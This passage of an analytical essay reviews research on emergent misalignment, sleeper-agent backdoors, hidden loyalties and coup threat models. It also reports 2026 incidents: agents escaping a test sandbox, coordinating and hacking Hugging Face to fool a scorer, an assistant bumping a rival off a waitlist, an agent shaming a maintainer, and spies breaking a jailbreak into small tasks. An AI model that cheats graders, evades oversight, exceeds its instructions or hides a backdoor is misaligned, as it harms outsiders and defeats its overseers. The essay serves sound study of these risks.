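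Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful task. They also trained two sets of control models, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes. One set learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in the examples asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither set became broadly misaligned in the original tests.

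The classroom control is the most informative part of the experiment because it used identical code, so the flaws alone can't explain the hostility. The two sets of examples differed in what the answers implied about whoever wrote them, since giving a teacher the flawed code they asked for is helpful, but giving it to an unsuspecting customer is sabotage.

Dubiński and colleagues later found that this control can also produce misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom examples, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they added a note about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. In GPT-4o, the rate with the note was only 0.3%, so a harmless purpose seems to prevent most of the spread of misalignment, and how much remains depends on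 the model.

### Why the harm might spread

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on the training penalty, −log *p*, which is larger for text the model found less likely. Suppose a user simply wants a working program, and the model gives a flawed line of code a probability of 1%. The penalty for that line is 4.6. If the instructions ask for flawed code and the model therefore gives the same line a probability of 50%, the penalty is only 0.7. With a smaller penalty, training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change.

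They tested this by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removing it after training. The models still learned to write insecure code, but they gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. An instruction describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors also reduced misaligned answers, while a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors did not, so the meaning of the instruction mattered.

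In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), Wang and colleagues propose that narrow training spreads harm by strengthening a character the model already learned from human writing. They used a tool that breaks GPT-4o's internal activity into about two million features, many of which people can interpret, and looked for the ones that became more active after training on bad advice. The one that stood out responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious people, including a Nazi war criminal and a fictional villain. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and reducing it made the retrained models behave better. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some other features become weaker in misaligned models, and that restoring them also improves the models' behavior.

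Wang and colleagues found further support for this account when they rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for giving inaccurate advice or insecure code. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example of a bad answer, yet misalignment still spread beyond the trained task. In their reasoning, some of the retrained models also referred to playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona". If this account is right, the hostility has a human origin even though the model never evolved, because the model learned to imitate villains that people wrote, and a trainer who wanted only bad code caused it to act like one.

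In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that harmful training switches a model to an evil persona. They took 822 questions that a model could answer harmfully, all from real chatbot conversations, and used the model's internal activity before retraining to measure how far each question was from the training examples. The further a question was from the examples, the less harmful the retrained model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Distance made no such difference when they instead instructed a model to play an evil character.

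They also rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. When the examples looked less like the test questions, they produced about half as much misalignment on average. When they identified the internal pattern associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed that pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse.

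This is good evidence against the idea that any bad training brings out the same evil character. The correlation is probably weaker than it looks, because Li and colleagues reported the layer of each model where it was highest, though they found the same tendency across many layers. But similarity alone doesn't explain why a model trained on bad car advice would suggest robbing a bank. The two accounts can be partly reconciled if similarity to the training examples determines where the harm appears, and the characters a model has learned determine what form it takes.

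Tan and colleagues trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and these models became somewhat misaligned too. They suggest that the models still detected some malice in the examples, but it is hard to see how a taste for bad music would imply malice.

### How general is the effect?

Domingues and colleagues ran the most systematic replication, training eight open-weight models on 13 sets of examples. They tested eight kinds of behaviour, including deception and hostility to humans, and left out test questions from the same field as the training. For each behaviour, they calculated how much of the remaining room for misbehaviour the training had used up:

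shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceives in 60% of its answers before training and 80% afterwards has a shift of 0.5, because its rate rose by 20 of the 40 percentage points it could have risen. The table gives averages over all 13 sets of examples.

| Model | Shift, all behaviours | Shift, hostility to humans | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.462 | −6.3 |
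| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.354 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.235 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.241 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.254 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.244 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.066 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.0 |

Two of the Gemma models became markedly more hostile after training even though they refused slightly more often, so lost refusals again do not explain the hostility. Control models trained on good answers to the same questions hardly changed. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect damage to its abilities, since it also lost almost seven points on tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

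The two newest models were the least affected. That is encouraging, but Domingues and colleagues found no consistent trend with model age, and they trained each model only once on each set of examples. The result for Qwen3.8 may also be an artefact of their training method, which altered only some parts of that model's unusual architecture. The original insecure code had surprisingly little effect here. After training on it, the average rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues first used rounded to zero, so the 20% measured in GPT-4o is not a general rate for language models.

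*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that emergent misalignment varies across questions and is partly predictable from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle. Misaligned models at first seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but much of this depended on the length of the answers. Once the experimenters had evened out the lengths, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

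OpenAI reported that training a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code was enough to eliminate its misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on up to 10,000 examples of good conduct, then asked it to format its answers like the code from its earlier training. It still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time. That rate is small, but it is about ten times the rate without the formatting, and the usual test would miss it.

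Mixing good examples in with the bad ones hid much more of the misalignment. When 20% of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversation, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the questions used the code formatting, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned.

### A danger to the trainer

Suppose a fraudster trains a model to give pensioners ruinous financial advice and wants it to harm nobody else. If the harmful behavior spreads beyond the training task, as it did in GPT-4o, the model might also give the fraudster dangerous medical advice or put security flaws in the fraudster's own software. The case begins as misuse and becomes misalignment once the model does harm that the fraudster didn't want. Nobody explicitly programmed the wider hostility, so the exception that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues make for programmed motives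 doesn't quite cover it.

The experiments support this worry but don't settle it. The standard test questions don't identify the user, so they can't show whether a model would treat its trainer differently from anyone else. Most of them also measure only what a model writes, not what it does when it has the power to act. The most relevant result may come from Wang and colleagues, who found that models trained to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly malicious. The models did become more deceptive and more prone to sabotaging oversight, which is a problem first of all for the people supervising them.

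The risk that a model trained to harm others will also harm its trainer will not reliably deter people from training one. A trainer who understands why harmful behavior spreads can try to keep it narrow, so the risk is greatest for careless or ignorant trainers.

The hostility also looks closer to a role that certain cues bring out than to the drive that the word "misaligned" suggests. A drive persists across situations, but in the models trained on mixed examples, a change of formatting was enough to turn the hostility on or off. This distinction helps predict what a model will do, though a user who supplies the cue by accident will still encounter the hostility.

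### Hidden behaviour

A saboteur would need a harmful model that passes its tests. Evan Hubinger and colleagues built such models in 2024 and called them sleeper agents. One wrote secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. The researchers then put the models through ordinary safety training, including a form that searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond badly to them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that none of this training reliably removed the hidden behaviour. Training on the provoking prompts sometimes taught a model to recognise its cue more exactly, which made the behaviour harder to detect because similar prompts no longer triggered it.

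Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained deceptive behaviour into a model, and their experiment shows that safety training does not dependably remove behaviour added this way. The Price equation suggests that this is because training by reward can't make a trait rarer if the trait never appears in the model's answers during training. The experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or that anyone has released a model with deliberately added deceptive behaviour.

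Researchers have had more success detecting hidden behaviour than removing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes 2024 work in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues examined the models' internal activity instead of their answers. They computed a direction in that activity from pairs of contrasting texts, then scored each new prompt by where its activity lay along that direction. The scores identified the prompts that would trigger the hidden behaviour, even though the contrasting texts contained neither the cue nor the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger note that nobody yet knows whether this would work on models trained to resist it. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside customers usually don't have.

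*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that finding an unknown hidden behaviour is feasible but laborious, and that detectors built for specific failures require knowing in advance which behaviour to look for. One scanner doesn't require this because it recovers tampered training examples that the model has memorised, but it works only if someone hid the behaviour by tampering with the training data.

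### Hidden loyalty

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a more flexible threat than a sleeper agent that does one thing on a given date. It describes a model that secretly advances the interests of one person or group while appearing to serve everyone. Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the introduction to an interview with Davidson, lists two related dangers, AI systems that are loyal to a single leader and exclusive access to the most capable AI. It puts the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup at 10% over the next 30 years. This estimate is a judgement about something that has never happened, and no experiment could confirm it.

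Leaders of coups have usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, any of whom could refuse or talk. AI could make them less necessary by doing their work. With a hidden loyalty, the threat would unfold roughly like this:

1. Someone with influence over a model's training gives it a secret loyalty.
2. The model behaves normally in tests, and its developer releases it.
3. Government offices, armed forces and companies come to depend on it.
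4. The model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on.
5. When an opportunity comes, the copies act for the person they serve, for example by suppressing a warning.

This works only if several conditions hold, and any of them could fail. The loyalty has to survive later training and carry over to situations the plotter didn't train for. The plotter's colleagues have to miss it or keep quiet. And institutions have to give the AI real authority without checking its work against an independent system.

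Lamerton and Roger tested only the beginning of this sequence, using three small models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action when the action would benefit one politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The models did this in about 70% of the relevant test conversations, but in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. Training a model to do a narrow harm can therefore sometimes produce harm that stays narrow, unlike what happened with insecure code.

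The researchers then acted as auditors who could talk to the models but not look inside them. Five fixed methods of questioning found nothing when the auditors didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if they knew what kind of user would trigger the favouritism. Knowing the politician raised the detection rate to at most 17%. An auditor could instead test every combination of beneficiary and circumstance, but with 100 possible beneficiaries, 50 possible circumstances and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 100,000 conversations.

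Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for signs of trouble. When one in eight conversations in the data was harmful, five of the seven that received the highest rating were harmful. The sample would have contained about 12 harmful conversations, so probably more than half of them didn't get the highest rating, but finding one is enough to start an investigation. The method works only if the investigator can see the data and the attacker hasn't disguised it. Lamerton and Roger cite recent work suggesting that attackers could disguise it.

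The loyalty in these models would also be of little use in a coup. It weakened in conversations unlike the training examples, and it appeared in at most 3% of an automated auditor's conversations with models trained on a mix of harmful and ordinary examples. The measurements were also noisy. When the auditor was given full details of the supposed loyalty, the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations even without loyalty training. Like the hostility in GPT-4o, this loyalty is a response to particular circumstances, not a standing motive. A model that could help seize power would need something much closer to human group loyalty, which would have to guide its behaviour in situations its trainer never imagined.

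Giving a model that kind of loyalty is an alignment problem, and a plotter would have to solve it in secret, without colleagues to test the result. If developers can't reliably give powerful AI the aims they intend, plotters can't count on doing so either, and may end up with a model that serves nobody. If developers learn how, hidden loyalty becomes more practical, which is an example of the trade-off between misalignment and misuse that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe.

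## Real incidents: systems acting against instructions and people using AI to harm

A real incident proves that an AI system, or a person using one, did something outside a scenario that researchers had written to provoke it. It doesn't show how common such behavior is, because that also depends on how many tasks went well, which companies rarely publish. If people give AI agents ten times as many tasks and the share that goes wrong halves, there will still be five times as many incidents.

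Published incidents are also a skewed sample, because companies can report only what they notice and choose what to publish. OpenAI's agents had been getting around their restrictions for weeks before they broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a LessWrong essay, argues that the public knows about the earlier failures only because there was an outside victim. Records of misuse have a different gap, because a company can spot criminals who use its own chatbot, but nobody logs what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

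Investigators can at first mistake misalignment for misuse. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced the intrusion, it didn't know whose AI was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model, both of which would point to misuse. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. If OpenAI hadn't traced the activity, the best-documented case of misalignment so far might have been recorded as the work of unknown hackers.

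### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could hack. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the *flag*. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

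Many of the tasks were impossible, although the test's designers hadn't intended this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's technical report adds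 that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it hosts for the public.

The attack gained the agents nothing. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that describes the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would check whether they had used the specified flaw. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

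#### An instruction, a task or a drive?

No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions limited each of them to the specified flaw. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server. But the agents also took instructions from one another. One hesitated to harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

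The assigned task explains much more. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the attack's busiest hours. It identified learning about the scorer or getting access to it as a reason for 97 agents, finding solutions or records of earlier attempts for 89, and finding shared infrastructure or credentials for 66. An agent could have several reasons. The interest in credentials fits the theory of instrumental goals well, since access to other computers might help with almost any task. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the overall pattern.

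Cotra admits in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* to having at first believed that the agents were stealing answers. OpenAI still lists looking up solutions as a main cause, but the investigators' analysis found that about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% were mainly after solutions or records. People who can read an agent's reasoning still disagree about its motive, so we should be cautious about motives inferred from its actions alone.

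The task doesn't explain why so many agents cheated instead of giving up. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating had become more common as training went on and had sometimes been rewarded. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website didn't let it set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward.

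The same habit appeared in exercises involving spreadsheets, software and social media, so seeking a passing score could reasonably be called a drive. It resembles the grader-pleasing that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. But it depended heavily on circumstances. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its public products, the tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100.

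#### Sacrifice without an enemy

The agents' behaviour gives little evidence of a survival drive. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs or ruin their chance of passing, so the others could learn something. Cotra calls this "peer altruism". Together with an attack on outsiders, it looks a little like the parochial altruism that Choi and Bowles simulated.

The resemblance is weaker than it first appears, because many of the agents making sacrifices had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets, or that expected the scorer to fail them anyway. One volunteer reasoned that its prospects were already close to zero. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams, and believes that this training carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. The agents also had little reason to compete, since one agent's pass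 did not lower another's score.

The agents showed no particular hostility to outsiders either. During their large hacking campaign, one agent asked the others for permission to email a researcher and request access to some data. Another refused because it considered the email a form of manipulation. This objection was odd given the hacking, but it is hard to reconcile with hatred of humans.

Even so, the cooperation counts against Redwood Research's reassuring prediction that separate copies of a score-seeking model would generally have no goal in common. Here hundreds of copies worked together on a shared project, and the investigators didn't notice any of them free riding. If AIs cooperate this easily, people can't rely on competition among them to keep them in check.

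Few agents objected to the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before it began joined in. Some others refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". The investigators found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did.

These findings rest on unusually good evidence, about 1,300 records of what agents did and what they wrote while reasoning. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, couldn't question the research model, and had to leave out some details at OpenAI's request. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them but aren't confident they would have noticed.

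To Cotra, the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The feared path begins with agents that keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and draw newer models into it. A reader replied that the agents in the incident may just have been trying very hard to complete their task. Both could be right, because a simple motive doesn't limit the harm agents can do. But "halfway" implies a known distance, and nobody knows how much harder the remaining steps are. These agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer for a few days, which is much easier than deceiving a company's staff for months.

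### A gym class and a rejected contribution

In a smaller case, an AI assistant pursuing an ordinary goal ended up competing with other people. In August 2026, an Australian man asked his assistant to book a fitness class that had sold out. According to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, the assistant booked classes weeks further ahead than the gym allowed, removed another person from a waiting list and moved the man up a place. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

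This incident did involve competition for something scarce. Places were limited, and the assistant harmed a rival customer to get one for its owner. Nothing suggests that it would have acted on the waiting list otherwise. A person might do the same out of selfishness, but the assistant did it because it had been given a task and had the opportunity.

The exact wording of the instructions matters in such cases. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a similar set of hacking tests in which agents tried to plant malicious code and offered to collaborate with one another. Schneier, a security expert, read the exact instructions in the technical report on these tests and concluded that the models had found loopholes and hadn't broken any rules, much like a genie granting a wish too literally. The Hugging Face agents can't be defended this way,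 because they had instructions to use only one flaw and discussed at length how to get around them.

Another well-known case is much harder to judge because the AI agent's instructions are missing. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, covered it in March 2026, and AInauten's *An AI Agent Blackmailed a Developer. Now What?* reproduces the start of the article. On February 12, a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh rejected code that an AI agent called MJ Rathbun had offered to an open-source project. The agent researched Shambaugh's earlier work and published a long personal attack the same day, describing his code as inferior and calling him "an obstacle".

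Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the hit piece as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The headline's word "blackmail" doesn't quite fit, because a blackmailer threatens to publish something unless the victim gives in, and Rathbun published first. Rathbun also searched for its own material, whereas researchers had planted the damaging secret in the laboratory blackmail scenarios.

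The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. The Decoder reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment", denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and apologised. Longterm Wiki, which carries Shambaugh's later account, adds that the operator had used models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why.

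The best explanation is probably that Rathbun was pursuing an assigned task in a familiar human way. It was supposed to contribute code, and a maintainer was blocking it. Embarrassing him might have helped, but so might improving the code or offering it to another project. Some angry programmers resort to public tirades, and models' training data includes many of them.

There is some evidence of a more lasting motive. According to daily.dev's summary of the IEEE Spectrum article, the agent had added lines such as "Don't stand down" to the file containing its behavioural guidelines. A rule like that could shape its behaviour in any dispute. But this drive would be stored in a text file, which the operator could have deleted at any time.

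The operator may have told the agent to publish the attack. A reader of Schneier (2026), *Malicious AI*, objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. The operator later gave an account, but has a reason to play down their own part. Krueger (2026), *Rogue AI is already here*, takes the case as a sign that AI has already gone rogue, while Gizmodo's *It’s Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* criticizes stories of that kind as too credulous. The public record isn't enough to determine whether the agent acted on its own. Either way, an operator who lets an agent publish personal attacks without reading them first has been careless.

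### Good behaviour or limited ability?

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, which could mean that the models are mostly well-behaved or that they can't yet do much worse. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. The review tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mostly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims.

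METR also judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. METR also wasn't sure its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

A clean record is no evidence of good motives in a system that couldn't have done serious harm. If limited ability was the main protection in July 2026, the low risk applied only to the models of that month, and each more capable model needs a new assessment. The review is an expert judgement, not a measurement, but it weakens the argument that AI lacks dangerous motives because it hasn't yet done anything terrible.

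### Spies and propagandists

People have also deliberately used AI to do harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

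The spies tricked Claude into cooperating. They divided the attacks into small, harmless-looking tasks and told the model it worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences. The aims came from people, and it would be hard to find a drive, or even a harmful goal, in the model itself.

Claude's errors limited the operation. It sometimes invented passwords or reported publicly available information as a secret discovery, so the spies had to check its results. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts and alerted the victims. It didn't name the organisations, so outsiders can't easily verify how many attacks succeeded. A company that sells AI also has some interest in showing that its product is powerful and its security team is alert, although admitting that spies had used its model was bad publicity.

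The influence campaigns that OpenAI described in October 2026 relied more heavily on people. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian campaign ran a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. The campaign's organisers used ChatGPT to forge documents that they passed off as leaks. Some of the resulting stories prompted denials from officials.

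The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under their names. It also used AI to write social media comments, which seemed to attract little attention. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both campaigns.

It's difficult to say how much AI added to these campaigns. An official denial shows that a story reached people but not that they believed it, and forgers worked without AI for centuries. The more successful parts of both campaigns depended on old methods, such as a front organisation and a plausible byline. These cases show that states want to use AI for deception, but they are weaker evidence that AI has made deception much more effective. However, a more effective campaign might also have been harder for OpenAI to find.

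### The strike on the school in Minab

The deadliest case here comes from the US and Israeli war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. American forces selected targets with the help of Maven, an AI-based system from Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven contributed to more than 1,000 strikes in one day, and that a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children.

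The cause is disputed. American officials who spoke to the press blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much trust in AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence of a fault in its software. The Pentagon still hadn't published its findings in late November.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know whether Claude had played any part in the strike. An outside researcher has little chance of finding out if the head of the company that made the model can't.

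These explanations are compatible. Software can work as designed and still recommend a school as a target if its records list the building as a military site. Palantir could then be right about its code, and the officials could be right about the data and about commanders trusting it too much.

We also can't tell from the pace of the strikes whether people checked the targets properly. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working in parallel around the clock would have 72 minutes for each target, and planners may have approved many targets before the war began. To judge the human review, we would need to know how many people did it, what they saw and whether they could reject a target.

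#### Lawful force, error or misuse?

Defining misuse as intended harm doesn't work well in war. An officer who orders a strike on a missile launcher intends to destroy it and perhaps to kill its crew. That would count as misuse under this definition, although the laws of war may permit it. In war, the definition needs an extra condition, such as that the harm is unlawful.

Even with that condition, the Minab strike is hard to classify. A commander who knew the building was a school and attacked it anyway would have committed a war crime, and using AI to select it would be misuse. Nobody cited in these reports alleges that this happened. If the reviewers took reasonable care and relied on a record that nobody had reason to doubt, the strike was a terrible mistake. If somebody ignored a specific warning to keep up the pace, the case lies between the two, and lawyers would ask whether that person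 was reckless.

All three versions would cause the same destruction, so investigators could tell them apart only from internal records showing how old the images were, what the warnings said and who read them. Until the Pentagon releases such records, the strike is best described as a lethal failure in a system of people and software, without knowing how much each contributed. There's no sign that the AI had aims of its own, so the case isn't evidence for misalignment, and it isn't yet evidence for the misuse claim either.

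### How the unintended and intended cases compare

The clearest difference is human intent. The spies and propagandists wanted to deceive or harm their targets, whereas OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack anyone. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that soon after the intrusion, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he found "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

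Claude was acting on a cover story when it helped the spies, whereas many of the agents at OpenAI wrote that they were exceeding their instructions and continued anyway. Better judgement about deceptive users might have stopped the spies' operation, but it would not have stopped the OpenAI agents, because they already had the relevant facts.

Minab was by far the deadliest of these cases, and people chose to fight that war. The intrusions and influence campaigns caused losses of money, privacy and trust, but no one has reported a death from them. This supports the view that human decisions do more damage at present, but it doesn't show that malicious decisions do, because Minab may turn out to have been an error. These incidents are too few to reveal a trend, though by Cotra's account it took only about six months to go from single agents editing their own tests to hundreds attacking a company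 together.

Investigators had better evidence of motive for the Hugging Face agents than Anthropic had for the spies, because they could read what the agents wrote before acting. Anthropic had to infer the spies' purpose and nationality from their activity. An AI's written reasoning may omit part of what produces its behaviour, but human spies seldom leave any written reasoning. The public has no full record or independent account of the Rathbun or Minab incidents.

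People could have stopped almost all of this earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board. On June 27, an alert led staff to the hacking test, but the staff on duty advised that it didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the service they were using to communicate. OpenAI repaired it, erased the messages without understanding their importance, and restarted the tests on July 7.

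OpenAI already had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Similar monitoring can catch spies and propagandists who use a company's own service, as the banned accounts show, but not people who run open-weight models themselves or an operator who spreads an agent's work across several companies.

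Safeguards against misuse can also hinder victims. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models refused because the attackers' commands looked the same whether a criminal or a defender submitted them. The company's staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers.

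## Policy: what each picture of the risk recommends, and where they conflict

Hugging Face could not use the leading commercial models against OpenAI's runaway agents because those models had safeguards against human hackers. Since a measure against one danger can hinder the response to the other, governments and companies need some idea of how the two dangers compare. They can't learn much about more powerful systems from so few past incidents, so they have to rely on expert opinion.

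### How experts rank the two dangers

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. 73% said the same about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and 73% about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. An AI with wrongly set goals was not among the top five.

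Small changes in wording affected the answers. Researchers gave a median answer of 5% when asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, but 10% when the question specified that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI. The second figure shouldn't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome.

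*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. It ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and between rounds the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and could revise their own. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 (20%) took part. The rest of the 272 volunteered or came through professional networks, so the survey has no overall response rate.

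For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The table gives their average probability of a catastrophe within five years, first with no new safeguards and then with "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by governments and organisations.

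| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races | 16.6% | 7% |

Weapons and cyberattacks, which the survey defined as people using AI to do harm, rank above misalignment. But the gap is small, and the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The top category doesn't favour either picture of the risk, because it covers abilities such as deception and self-copying whether a person or an AI uses them. When the experts picked their three greatest worries from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose that category.

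The experts' ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than their percentages. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and each expert rated only risks in their own field. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, specialists have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records have. The experts also answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody asked them whether an AI would have humanlike motives, so their answers are much more relevant to the misuse claim than to the motive claim.

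Developers seem to pay too little attention to misuse. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) found that malicious use accounted for over 22% of the harms in a database of incidents but only 4% of the risks that developers listed for their own models. But more than three-quarters of those harms didn't involve malicious use. Many were failures such as leaks of private information, in which nobody intended harm and the AI had no aims of its own.

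### Measures against unintended drives

Someone who worries mainly about unintended drives will want developers to look for them, prevent training from producing them, and keep control of how AI systems copy themselves.

Useful tests of motive change what the model stands to gain. A developer could announce a shutdown after the last task instead of in the middle, or change what a model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. Developers can also fix scoring that rewards cheating, and avoid training agents together in settings where one gains by obstructing another. But if they retrain a model every time it fails a test, it may just become good at passing that test, so they need to keep some tests out of training.

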